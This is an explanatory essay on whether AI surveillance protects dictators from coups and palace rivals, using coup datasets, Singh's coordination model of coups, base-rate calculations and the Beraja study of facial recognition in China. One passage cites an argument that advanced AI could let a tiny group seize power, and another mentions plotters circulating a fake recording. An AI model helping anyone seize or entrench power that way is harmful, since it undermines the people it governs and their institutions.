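# Does AI protect dictators from coups and palace rivals?

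## How do dictators lose power?

A dictator, or autocrat, is a ruler whom citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections. Some dictators die in office or hand power to a son. Others are removed by crowds, foreign armies or assassins, and many by people who served them, such as generals, ministers, security chiefs and relatives. Rulers have long used informers and secret police to guard against these dangers. They can now also use artificial intelligence (AI), software that searches and sorts far more messages, images and records than any staff of officers could. A ruler might have more reason to use AI to watch his own palace than to watch the public, its more familiar target, depending on where the danger lies. To find out where it lies, political scientists have counted cases back to 1946.

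### The public and the inner circle

Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), divides the politics of dictatorship into two conflicts. In one, which he calls the problem of authoritarian control, the ruler and his associates face the population they exclude from power. His example is Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania. In December 1989 the government called a rally in Bucharest for Ceaușescu to condemn riots in the town of Timișoara. The crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him, protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was a prisoner, and soldiers shot him and his wife after a summary military trial.

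The other conflict is between the dictator and the people who help him rule. No dictator personally controls enough soldiers, money and administrators to govern alone, so he needs what Svolik calls a ruling coalition, the people who support him and who, together with him, hold enough power to keep the regime in place. When Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in 2000, he depended on a coalition that his father had built from old comrades-in-arms, business elites and Baath Party officials. The problem of authoritarian power-sharing is how to keep such people both obedient and satisfied.

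In Svolik's explanation of why power-sharing fails, the dictator and his allies agree on who gets which offices and how much of the spoils. No independent court can enforce the agreement, and everyone involved knows that violence may settle a dispute. The dictator gains if he takes somewhat more than his share, say by putting his own man in a ministry that an ally used to control. The allies' only effective deterrent is the threat to depose him. But a rebellion might fail, and even a small doubt about its success makes the threat less believable, so the dictator gets away with some encroachments. Each one weakens the allies. Svolik calls the regime a contested autocracy while the allies can still credibly threaten the dictator. After enough encroachments they no longer can, and he becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat.

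Few rulers get that far. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi did, and none of them lost power to his inner circle. Stalin died after a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam, and an uprising brought down Qaddafi. Their reigns were unusually long. *Dictators Who Dominate* (McGovern 2016), a doctoral thesis that draws on Svolik's data, reports that dictators spend a median of 3.5 years in office and a mean of 7.2. Only about one in ten lasts twenty years or longer.

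Secrecy makes the bargain between a dictator and his allies harder to keep. Allies who cannot see what he is doing may mistake an innocent appointment for a power grab and rebel. Svolik argues that politburos, ruling councils and similar bodies help because they meet regularly and follow known rules, so members can exchange information and notice when the dictator breaks the agreement. Through a committee, the ruler and his allies learn about each other. An AI surveillance system that reports only to the ruler may help him find a plot, but it does nothing to reassure his allies because it gives them no information about him.

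Researchers still use Svolik's division or something close to it. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's literature survey (2026) divides the dangers to non-democratic rulers into internal ones, such as palace coups and the breakdown of the support coalition, and external ones, such as mass protests and revolutions.

### Ruler, regime and coup

A regime is the group that rulers come from, along with the rules it uses to choose them, and it can outlast any one ruler. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, who compiled a dataset on the breakdown of autocracies, distinguish three possible outcomes when a dictator falls. The regime may continue under someone else, or a democracy or a new dictatorship may replace it.

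Argentina's military government of 1966 to 1973 shows how a dictator can lose power while the regime survives. Coups toppled two of its three leaders. General Juan Carlos Onganía lost the presidency to his fellow commanders in 1970, and General Roberto Levingston lost it to them the following year. The armed forces stayed in power through both coups. Anything that made the junta as a whole more secure against the public would have done little to protect either man.

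A coup is an illegal attempt by insiders to remove the ruler, and an insider is anyone within the regime whose office gives access to force, money or the ruler himself. Scholars' definitions differ slightly. The most widely used comes from the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, and Zhu (2024) follows it in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. It requires that the attempt be illegal and overt, that the perpetrators belong to the military or another elite within the state, and that their target be the sitting executive. Svolik counts any forced removal by a regime insider, whether soldier or civilian. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2015) defines a coup as a seizure of power by an elite faction, whether or not it changes the nature of the regime. A broad definition best suits a question about palace rivals, since an interior minister or a half-brother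 can be as dangerous as a general. All these definitions exclude the self-coup, in which a sitting leader breaks the constitution to stay in power.

Coups often involve no violence. The documentation of *svolik_leader*, a cleaned copy of Svolik's data on individual dictators, lists 202 exits by coup, but only about 19 percent of all exits, or roughly 119, involved violence. Even if all of those violent exits were coups, about 80 other coups succeeded through the threat of force alone. Such a plot may consist of a few conversations and an agreement about who will refuse to take the ruler's calls, which gives a monitoring system much less to detect than the movement of an armoured brigade would.

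### The count for 1946 to 2008

Svolik tested the belief that dictators mainly fall to popular uprisings. He identified all 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least one day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by non-constitutional means, excluding interim leaders. He could not establish unambiguously how 13 of them fell. The other 303 lost power in the following ways.

| How the ruler lost power | Rulers | Share of the 303 |
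|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders (coup) | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders removed more than six times as many dictators as uprisings did, and more than three times as many as uprisings and pressure to democratise combined. Coups still outnumbered every other cause when Svolik excluded rulers who had lasted less than a year, so the pattern isn't due only to short-lived rulers.

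Dictators' successors tend to come from the government's own side. Of the 708 spells in office in the *svolik_leader* data, 420 belonged to people who had openly sided with the government before they took over, and only 80 to people who had openly opposed it. These figures cover every way of coming to power, including inheritance and party selection, so they don't show who carries out coups.

Svolik's two-thirds is a share of rulers who were forced out, so it excludes those who died naturally or left through a constitutional process, such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. The fuller data include them. Of the 708 spells in office, 65 have no recorded exit, in most cases presumably because the ruler was still in office when the data end. Of the remaining 643, 202 ended in coups (three fewer than in the book), 86 in illness or death, and 59 when interim leaders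 stepped down as arranged. Coups therefore account for about 31 percent of all exits, or 35 percent without the interim leaders. The claim that most dictators fall to coups is true only of those who were forced out.

Telling a coup from a lawful change of leader also takes judgment. In October 1964 Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues removed Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader through a vote of the party's Central Committee, and Svolik counts this as a coup. Other rulers in the data resigned, fell ill or left by a collective decision of their party or junta, but colleagues may have forced some of them out. If so, the 31 percent figure is somewhat too low.

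For studying surveillance, a more serious limit is that a list of rulers who fell includes only the plots that worked. Zhu, using the Powell-Thyne list, counts 491 coup attempts worldwide since 1950, of which about half succeeded. There is little good evidence about plots that never became attempts. The Center for Systemic Peace records plots that governments report having thwarted, and has a separate category for plots that officials only allege, often to justify repressing opposition leaders. A list of plots that surveillance stopped would be the best evidence that it works, but the people who could supply one have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

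### How the pattern has changed

Svolik's figures are averages over sixty-three years, and how autocrats lost power changed a good deal in that time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, extended his data to 2012. In the 1960s and 1970s, coups removed about half of the autocrats who lost power. In the last decade of the data, they removed less than 10 percent. The share removed by revolts rose from 4 percent to 12 percent after the end of the Cold War, and to a quarter between 2010 and 2012.

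These percentages cover all exits, including constitutional ones, so they should be compared with the 31 percent above, not the 68. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also describe a coup as a seizure of power by the military, which is narrower than Svolik's wording, although their figures up to 2008 come from his data. The decline of coups is a firmer finding than the one-in-four figure for revolts because it stretches over decades. The revolt figure covers only three years, during which the Arab uprisings brought down four long-serving rulers, in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen.

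*The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, attributes the decline in coups first to a change in the kinds of dictatorship that remained after the Cold War. Military regimes made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and under 10 percent by the time they wrote. In a military regime a coup is the ordinary way to change leaders, almost like a vote of no confidence in a parliament, so fewer juntas meant fewer coups. Zhu's statistical work is consistent with this, since he finds that military and personalist regimes are far more prone to coup attempts than dominant-party regimes. The other explanation is that several Western countries began to suspend aid after coups against elected governments, which reduced what plotters could gain. These suspensions did not always last. The United States announced a suspension of military aid to Egypt after the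 2013 coup and partly resumed it the following April.

Neither explanation involves catching plotters, and whether heavier surveillance also reduced coups is a harder question. Still, a fall in the number of coups does not prove that insiders have become harmless. Zhu stresses that coup attempts are selective. They occurred in only about 4 percent of country-years since 1950 but succeeded about half the time, which suggests that plotters, who face prison, exile or death if they fail, wait until their chances look good. If so, anything that makes success less likely will mostly deter attempts, and the data can't distinguish a dictator whose precautions work from one whose generals are content.

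Coups also came back, with at least eleven succeeding between 2020 and 2025. Soldiers seized power in Mali in 2020 and 2021, in Myanmar, Guinea and Sudan in 2021, twice in Burkina Faso in 2022, in Niger and Gabon in 2023, and in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in 2025. Zhu, using the Powell-Thyne list, gives a total of 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024. Colpus and the Cline Center's coup dataset keep separate lists, and the totals vary with coding rules, such as whether to include a plot that never led to action or an attack on a figurehead president while someone else held real power.

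These totals cannot simply replace Svolik's, because they include coups against democracies. The presidents whom soldiers overthrew in Burkina Faso in January 2022 and Niger in 2023 had won elections, as had Myanmar's governing party. Other recent coups fit Svolik's pattern closely. In Gabon, officers deposed Ali Bongo, whose family had held the presidency since 1967. In Burkina Faso, Paul-Henri Damiba took power in January 2022 and lost it that September to another officer, Ibrahim Traoré, while the military stayed in charge. Coups did not die out with the Cold War, but their revival does not show that insiders again account for two-thirds of the dictators who fall by force.

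### When a protest becomes a coup

This section has so far given each ruler one cause of downfall, but crowds and insiders often bring down a ruler together. Ceaușescu is Svolik's model of a ruler defeated by the masses, but the crowd prevailed after the army stopped using force against it. In Egypt in 2011, Hosni Mubarak faced weeks of mass protest, and when he left, a council of generals took over the government. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count him among the rulers unseated by protests, though someone who focused on the generals would call his fall something close to a coup.

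Protests can set off a coup in several ways. A large demonstration can force the ruler to order his soldiers to fire on the crowd, which they may not want to do. Officers who hesitate have publicly disobeyed him and may be punished if he survives, so removing him may come to look safer. Protests can also help insiders coordinate. A general who privately thinks the ruler is finished cannot easily sound out his colleagues on an ordinary day, but when protesters fill the capital, he knows his colleagues have seen them too. A junta or ruling party may also remove its leader to keep itself in power. Madagascar's 2025 coup began with protests over water and power cuts. An army unit then sided with the demonstrators, and its commander became head of state.

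In the *svolik_leader* data, a military revolt that brings down a leader counts as a popular revolt if the public took part on a large scale, so mixed cases like these add to the uprising total. The 32 uprisings in Svolik's table probably include several that would have failed had the security forces held together, so the table may understate how much depends on insiders. But some of the 205 coups may have happened only because unrest gave the plotters an opening, and a ruler who had prevented the unrest might have avoided them.

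A ruler deciding whether to aim surveillance at the public or at his officers has no clear-cut choice, because watching either group can help against both coups and uprisings. Watching the public can prevent some coups by stopping the unrest that gives plotters an opportunity. Some uprisings can be defeated by watching the officer corps, since a crowd rarely wins while the army obeys the ruler.

### What protection from insiders would be worth

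In Svolik's count, insiders carried out 205 of the 303 removals of dictators between 1946 and 2008. If AI or anything else had halved removals by insiders and changed nothing else, there would have been about 102 fewer, reducing the total by 34 percent. Halving removals by popular uprising instead would have prevented 16, or about 5 percent of the total. Also halving the number of rulers who stepped down under public pressure to democratise would have raised that reduction to about 10 percent.

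The calculation assumes that blocking one kind of threat does not lead to another, which is unlikely to be entirely true. Officers who dare not plot in a quiet year can wait for a protest and then refuse to shoot, or one of them can act alone and try to shoot the ruler. If a third of the averted coups took another form, the benefit of halving coups would drop from 34 percent to about 23 percent, still well above anything the ruler could gain by halving uprisings.

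The choice of period makes a larger difference than displacement does. Coups made up 31 percent of all exits from 1946 to 2008, so halving them would have prevented about 16 exits in every hundred. In the 1960s and 1970s, when coups made up about half of exits, it would have prevented 25. On the figures that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz give for the decade before 2012, it would have prevented fewer than five. Halving revolts would have prevented six exits in every hundred at their average share since the Cold War, and about twelve at their share from 2010 to 2012. On the most recent of these figures, then, halving revolts would have kept more dictators in office than halving coups. The coups since 2020 have made insiders a larger threat again, but the list of those coups mixes democracies with dictatorships, so we can't tell from it how much larger. The long-run figures are strong evidence that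 protection from insiders is valuable to a dictator, but weaker evidence that it is more valuable today than protection from the public.

The AI apparatus that might protect a dictator consists of the systems that collect and analyse data for the regime's security, and the agencies, firms and engineers that run them. Interception equipment and spyware, which is software that secretly copies the contents of a phone, capture messages and calls. Phone companies' records show who contacted whom, when and for how long. They also give each handset's rough location, which can reveal that two colonels who never write to each other may be meeting. Bank and property databases show movements of money. Personnel files show who trained together, who missed a promotion and who commands the units nearest the capital. Cameras with face and number-plate recognition can follow people who leave their phones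 at home. Language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, translate the text and transcribed speech and summarise it briefly enough for an officer to read in a morning. Other programs combine the records and rank people by how far their behaviour departs from its usual pattern.

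## Can AI detect a plot among a few powerful people?

Phone records, bank data and camera footage can reveal a plot only if they capture some of the plotting, and how much they capture depends on how people organise the coup.

### How a coup is organised

To find out why some coups succeed and others fail, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 for his book *Seizing Power* (2014), drawing on 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups. He sees coups as games of uncertainty, according to a review on the defence website War on the Rocks. He rejects the common view that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, and the view that it is a kind of election, in which soldiers back the side they prefer.

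His model is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. Suppose a colonel who commands a battalion near the capital hears that the army has deposed the president. He may like the president, but one battalion is unlikely to decide the outcome, so his choice mostly affects what happens to him. Officers who join the coup face prison or execution if it fails, and so do officers who resist it if it succeeds. When the two penalties are about equally bad, the colonel should join if he thinks the coup is more likely than not to succeed, and otherwise hold back. Meanwhile, the other commanders are guessing what he will do. A coup can therefore succeed even when most officers would have preferred the president to stay, or fail even when the army despises him.

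Plotters have to make people believe that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact". According to the review in Australian Outlook, plotters bluff high-ranking officers into thinking that most of the army has joined them. Rebels so often seized radio and television stations for this reason, according to Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017*. A broadcast reaches every commander, and each knows that the others have heard it too. In July 2016, Turkish plotters took over the state broadcaster and had a presenter read out their statement, but President Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call, and nobody could still believe that the outcome was settled.

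High rank helps with the bluff. According to the Australian Outlook review, plotters' rank and success are highly correlated in Singh's data. A chief of staff can summon the commanders to a meeting and tell them that the president is finished, whereas a captain needs a radio station to reach them.

A coup begins with a secret stage, in which a small core of plotters agrees to act and then approaches the few others whose help it needs, perhaps the commander of the presidential guard or the officer who controls army communications. Anyone they approach may report them, so they are likely to start with something they could later explain away, such as a complaint about promotions. They don't have to recruit the whole army this way, because most officers will choose a side only once the coup has begun. On the evening before a successful coup, most of the officers who will support it don't yet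 know they will, and someone who read all their messages would correctly conclude that they were loyal. A monitoring system can therefore find only the plotters and the people they have approached.

### What a plot leaves behind

Each step can leave some data, and until the last one each has an ordinary explanation.

| Step | Data it may leave | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A core forms | Phones in the same place out of hours, new patterns of calls | Friendship, staff work |
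| The core sounds out others | Visits between people who seldom meet, remarks near a microphone | Grumbling about pay or promotion |
| Units get ready | New duty rosters, requests for fuel and ammunition | An exercise, a parade, a security alert |
| The plotters strike | Troop movements, calls to commanders, broadcasts | Few that last beyond the first hour |

The final step of a plot produces the most data, but the ruler has the least time to use it. Monitoring can still help. If phones and vehicle trackers show that only two battalions have left their barracks, the ruler can tell the other commanders, which weakens the plotters' bluff that they have wide support. AI might also help the plotters, who could circulate a fake recording of a respected general announcing that he has joined them.

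The early steps of a plot are hardest to spot when the plotters are senior. In the Soviet coup of August 1991, which Singh covers in a chapter, the plotters included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the state security agency. They all had official reasons to talk to one another. A captain has no such reason to visit three garrisons in a fortnight. Monitoring should therefore work best against plots by junior officers, which are also less likely to succeed.

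### What AI adds

AI's first advantage over older methods is that it can compare everyone with everyone else. If a regime has 3,000 insiders worth watching, they form about 4.5 million pairs, and no staff of analysts could check each pair for meetings that neither person had a reason to hold. Software can do so every night and combine the results with other records. It might find that a brigade commander has changed his duty roster, that his phone went silent on the same two evenings as an interior ministry official's, and that the official's brother-in-law has just moved money abroad. None of these facts would interest an officer who saw it alone, and an old-fashioned security service might hold them in three different departments.

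AI also makes a ruler less dependent on informants. Informants invent plots to earn money or ruin a rival. They also stay silent about real ones, and Singh's model suggests why. An officer who hears of a plot must guess whether it will succeed, because if he reports it and the plotters win anyway, they can punish him. Waiting may be safest. Phone and bank records reach the security service regardless of who looks likely to win. But insiders with their own interests still decide what to collect and which alerts the ruler sees.

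Monitoring may help a dictator most by making it more dangerous to recruit plotters. Suppose each approach to a potential recruit has probability *p* of exposing the plot, either because the person reports it or because a system detects the contact. If the approaches are independent, a plot that involves *n* of them stays secret with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ten approaches at 5 percent risk each, that probability is about 60 percent. If AI raises the risk per approach to 15 percent, it falls to about 20 percent.

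The plotters can respond by approaching fewer people. If each approach has a 15 percent chance of exposing the plot, a plot with four approaches stays secret 52 percent of the time, nearly as often as before. But approaching fewer people also makes the coup weaker. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup that stays secret until its launch succeeds 80 percent of the time with ten people approached and 50 percent with four.

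| People approached | Risk per approach | Plot stays secret | Coup succeeds overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 48% |
| 4 | 5% | 81% | 41% |
| 10 | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| 4 | 15% | 52% | 26% |

The plotters do best with ten recruits under light monitoring and with four under heavy monitoring, and their best chance of success drops from 48 percent to 26 percent. The drop would be larger if they still recruited ten. Heavier monitoring has this effect without anyone having to identify a plotter in advance from a list of 3,000 names.

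Nobody has measured *p* in a real regime, and the independence assumption can mislead in both directions. Plotters turn first to the people they trust most, so the four they keep are probably safer than the six they drop. If those four carried a risk of 8 percent each, the plot would stay secret 72 percent of the time. But one bugged phone can expose every conversation its owner has, which makes keeping the plot small much less useful. A coup may also come to require fewer people. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Centre for AI Strategy, argues in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* that advanced AI could let very small groups take power without needing others to take part.

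### Few plotters among many loyal officials

Making recruitment dangerous is a different task from identifying the plotters among the whole elite. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an American scientific review of lie detectors, how often any such test makes mistakes depends on its accuracy, the threshold for a positive result, and the base rate, meaning how common the thing it looks for is. The base rate is the problem when the test is looking for plots.

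Suppose that six of the 3,000 insiders are plotting, and that a system flags 90 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of loyal people, which would be impressive accuracy. On average, it would flag 5.4 plotters and 30 of the 2,994 loyal insiders, so only about 15 percent of the people flagged would be guilty. For half of them to be guilty, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one loyal person in 550.

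A list like this is still useful. Before the system ran, any given insider had a 0.2 percent chance of being a plotter. For someone on the list, the chance is about 75 times higher. The list is also short enough, at 35 people, for officers to investigate each one. If a second check, such as following them for a month, again caught 90 percent of the plotters and wrongly implicated 10 percent of the loyal, about five plotters and three loyal people would remain. But the second check has to rest on different evidence. If an officer already knows that the system flagged a man, the officer's impression that the man is evasive adds little.

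The example also assumes that a plot exists. Plots must be more common than the coup attempts that Zhu counted in 4 percent of country-years, but nobody knows by how much. If a regime faced a plot in one year out of ten, a system that ran every year would flag around 300 loyal people for every five plotters over the decade, and under 2 percent of its alerts would be correct. There would be fewer false alarms if the system flagged the same loyal people each year and officers learned to ignore them, but officers could then miss any of them who later joined a plot.

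An error rate of 1 percent may be optimistic. Programs that look for unusual behaviour will find plenty of it among loyal officials, who take bribes, have affairs, hide illnesses and move money abroad in case they fall from favour. People with such secrets switch off their phones and meet in odd places, as plotters do. Comparing every pair of insiders makes the problem worse. If a suspicious coincidence occurs by chance in one pair out of 10,000, then 4.5 million pairs will produce 450 of them.

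### Forecasting a coup and naming a plotter

For years, researchers have used statistics and machine learning to estimate how likely a coup is in a given country over the next month or year. This is easier than finding plotters, so their record doesn't show whether AI can find them.

Forecasting models are moderately good at identifying which countries are at risk of a coup, but most of their warnings are false alarms. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017) tested several models on the years 2007 to 2016. One measure, the AUC-ROC, gives the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with a coup than to one without. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The models scored between about 0.73 and 0.84. The other measure combines precision, the share of warnings that come true, with recall, the share of coups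 that the model warned about. It also has a maximum of 1, and the models scored only 0.02 to 0.05. Averaged over looser and stricter warning thresholds, roughly two to five of every hundred warnings were correct.

The second score is not as bad as it looks, because coups are rare and random guessing would score only about as high as the rate at which they occur. But that score matters more than the first to a ruler who must act on a warning. The forecasters also had a problem with false positives, even though they were sorting countries whose recent history anyone can look up.

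Forecasters also found it hard to predict how many coups to expect. Good Authority published a forecast of about five attempts in 2017, three of them successful, but the article warned that this was probably too high because the models relied heavily on data from years with five to ten attempts. The average since 2001 had been two to four a year. A model trained on past data will be slow to reflect changes in plotters' habits, or a decline in plotting.

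None of the data in these models identifies a plotter. For the 2020 forecasts, Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* lists sources on leaders, elections, ethnic power relations, democracy, infant mortality and mobile phones per head. Singh found that a past successful coup makes another attempt much more likely, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* A ruler whose country has high infant mortality and a history of coups may learn from a forecast that he is in danger. He probably knew that already, and he still can't tell which officers might be plotting. At most, the forecast gives him a better base rate for judging alerts from his monitoring system, because any given alert is more likely to be right in a year when a plot is more likely.

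Data are scarce even for predicting coups in whole countries. CoupCast, a machine-learning project now directed by Jonathan Powell of the Powell-Thyne list, produced monthly estimates of coup risk until August 2021. *Predicting Regime Change* reports that its training data held only 600 positive examples and calls the task a small-data problem. Developers can train a credit-card fraud detector on many thousands of confirmed frauds.

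The shortage of examples is far worse for individual plotters. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* records conspiracies as well as failed and successful coups, but its entries are events, and a security service would need examples of people. One regime might know of a handful of plots in its own history, some of them invented. A program trained on the regime's files on these plots would pick out people who resembled those the secret police had arrested before, guilty or not.

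Language models partly avoid this problem because they can interpret a conversation without first studying hundreds of past conspiracies. Given a transcript of two generals discussing a fishing trip, a model might well flag details that don't fit a real trip. This helps only if the conversation was recorded. Officers also complain a great deal, and how often a model would mistake ordinary complaints for conspiracy is unknown, at least outside the security services.

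### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, a *Journal of Democracy* article, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make the most developed argument that AI will disappoint dictators. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, a level of suspicion above which the regime acts. With a lower threshold, the regime catches opponents it would otherwise miss, but it also punishes more innocent people, which breeds resentment. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better software can change the trade-off but can't eliminate it.

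AI may struggle to detect such a plot for three reasons. First, real threats are rare. If a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, it will flag thousands of innocent people. Second, people adapt by inventing code words, leaving their phones at home and avoiding whatever sets off the alarm. Third, officials distort the data. Local officials hide incidents when ordered to show stability and invent threats when ordered to show vigilance. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, Chinese officials reportedly turned the health codes of angry depositors red, which stopped them from travelling to protest. An official who could alter loyalty scores could similarly harm a rival minister.

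Anastasopoulos and Lian's base-rate argument is about the public, and it is weaker for palace insiders. In their example, about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat. Among the 3,000 insiders, about one in seven of those flagged was a real threat. Security services can carefully investigate 35 suspects, but not 10,000.

A ruler hunting a conspiracy also has an advantage over one hunting scattered dissidents because the system doesn't need to catch every plotter. Plotters know one another, so interrogating one may soon expose the rest. This lets the ruler set a high threshold. The table shows three made-up settings for the same system and the same six plotters.

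| Setting | Plotters it flags | Loyal people it flags | Plotters caught | Loyal people flagged | Share of list guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 98% | 10% | 5.9 | 299 | 2% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 5.4 | 30 | 15% |
| Strict | 50% | 0.1% | 3 | 3 | 50% |

On the strict setting, the system misses half of the plotters, but if its misses were independent, it would miss all six only 1.6 percent of the time. The ruler would have a list of six people, half of them guilty, and a very good chance of uncovering the plot.

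The system's misses are unlikely to be independent. If six plotters agree to meet only in person and put nothing in writing, it will tend to miss all of them. The argument that people adapt to surveillance is stronger for the elite than for the public, because senior officials know roughly what the security service can see, and a few of them may have approved buying the system. A general who suddenly leaves his phone at home draws attention, but he can instead hold the conversation during a car journey or an inspection tour that was already in his diary. Moving the threshold won't help the ruler then, because the system has recorded nothing that distinguishes the general from a loyal one.

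A ruler watching the palace has fewer errors to fear than one watching the public, but each error is more dangerous. If the police wrongly detain a shopkeeper, they add to a grievance that may or may not matter some day. A divisional commander who is wrongly suspected has troops, friends in other divisions and some idea of what happens to people under suspicion. Missing a real threat is also more dangerous, since an undetected dissident may organise a march, while an undetected guard commander may end the reign. "There's no perfect setting," Anastasopoulos says in *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, the University of Georgia's account of the research.

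The ruler can reduce the harm of a false alarm a little by acting quietly. Instead of arresting a commander the system has flagged, he can post him to an embassy, give him a new deputy or watch him more closely, and a loyal man may put up with any of these. These measures do less harm than a purge if the commander is innocent, but they are less certain to stop a real plot.

Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge that AI works much better once the state has a suspect. It can confirm who someone is far more reliably than it can pick dangerous people out of a crowd. AI seems most likely to expose a palace plot in the same way, after the state gets a name from a rumour or an informant. The system could then list everyone that person has met in the past six months. An investigator who once needed weeks to assemble such a list could have it in an afternoon, possibly before the plotters learned that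 anyone suspected them. AI would therefore make informants more valuable, though the ruler would no longer have to rely on them alone.

### Screening people for loyalty

A ruler might prefer to find unreliable people before they plot at all. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a book chapter he summarised on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes have tended to soften when a leader died, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China did after Mao. Succession is therefore the key to how long they last, and the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". A technology that could screen insiders for loyalty would help solve it, because a regime could refuse to promote the next Khrushchev or Gorbachev decades before he came near the top.

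*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists advanced lie detection among the technologies that could help a totalitarian ruler, because it might make "dissidents and conspirators" easier to identify.

Singh's account of coups gives a reason to doubt that loyalty tests would protect a ruler as well as this suggests. In his model, an officer joins a coup because he expects it to succeed, and he may well have liked the ruler when he took the test. A loyalty test would therefore do more to keep out the people who start plots than the much larger number who go along with them. That would still help a ruler a lot, if the test works.

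The United States has tried something similar on its own officials with the polygraph, which measures physical reactions such as pulse and breathing while a person answers questions. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) reports the findings of a National Research Council review. In investigations of a known event, such as a particular crime, polygraphs distinguished lies from truth at rates well above chance, though far from perfectly. They were too inaccurate to screen staff for spies. In screening, an examiner has no specific incident to ask about and must ask general questions, which may make an honest employee anxious about some minor lapse.

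The review described a case similar to the one with 3,000 insiders, CBS News reported, in which ten of 10,000 employees were spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of the ten would also fail about 1,600 honest employees, a false-positive rate of 16 percent, compared with 1 percent in the earlier example. At those rates, testing the 3,000 insiders, six of them plotters, would flag almost 500 people, of whom about 1 percent would be guilty.

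Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the panel, explained to IT World Canada that raising the threshold shortens the list but lets more spies through. People may also be able to alter their results by counting backwards in their heads, according to the same article. Congress told the Department of Energy to rework its polygraph programme with the review in mind. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* still listed the options as narrowing the screening, expanding it, studying it further or abolishing it for applicants and employees.

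AI might detect deception from voices, faces and years of messages far better than a polygraph does from a pulse. Its developers would need to prove this by testing it on a good number of officials known to be hiding a plot and many more known to be loyal. A dictator could supply those two groups only by already having a reliable way to tell plotters from loyal officials, which would make the test unnecessary.

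## Do regimes use AI on their own elites or mainly on the public?

Outsiders learn how dictators use AI mostly from government contracts, officials who talk to reporters, and leaks, because dictators don't publish the results of tests on their generals.

Most of this evidence concerns the public, and a smaller part concerns officials, few of whom could threaten a ruler. A county official who awards road contracts commands no soldiers and may never meet the dictator. Catching him taking a bribe may improve the roads, but it doesn't protect the ruler from the commander of his guard.

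### The public

The most thorough study of AI and political control covers facial recognition in China in the 2010s, before police had language models. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether local police bought more of the technology after unrest, and whether it then reduced unrest.

They measured unrest with GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world, and found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To measure purchases, they searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for ones awarded to any of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. About 28,000 of the contracts with these firms came from police and other public security bodies. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

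Beraja and colleagues tracked unrest and police purchases of facial recognition each quarter in every prefecture, a unit of government between the province and the county. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. A fast-growing city might have had more protests and more police spending without one causing the other, so they checked the timing. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more just after it.

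Beraja and colleagues also used the weather, because rain and thunder affect whether people gather in the street but otherwise give the police no obvious reason to buy software. When the researchers counted only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

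The effect of the purchases is harder to measure because police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation change towards such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the same change raised unrest by about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. AI and cameras together halved the effect of the weather, while cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services also made no detectable difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

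The figure of a quarter is imprecise. It narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance in the simplest version of the analysis but meets it with the full set of controls. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

The study's main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by the central and provincial governments. An order for software to watch generals would presumably come from the central government, and it might not appear in a public database at all. The study is good evidence that police used AI against protest, but it could not have detected monitoring of the regime's own elites.

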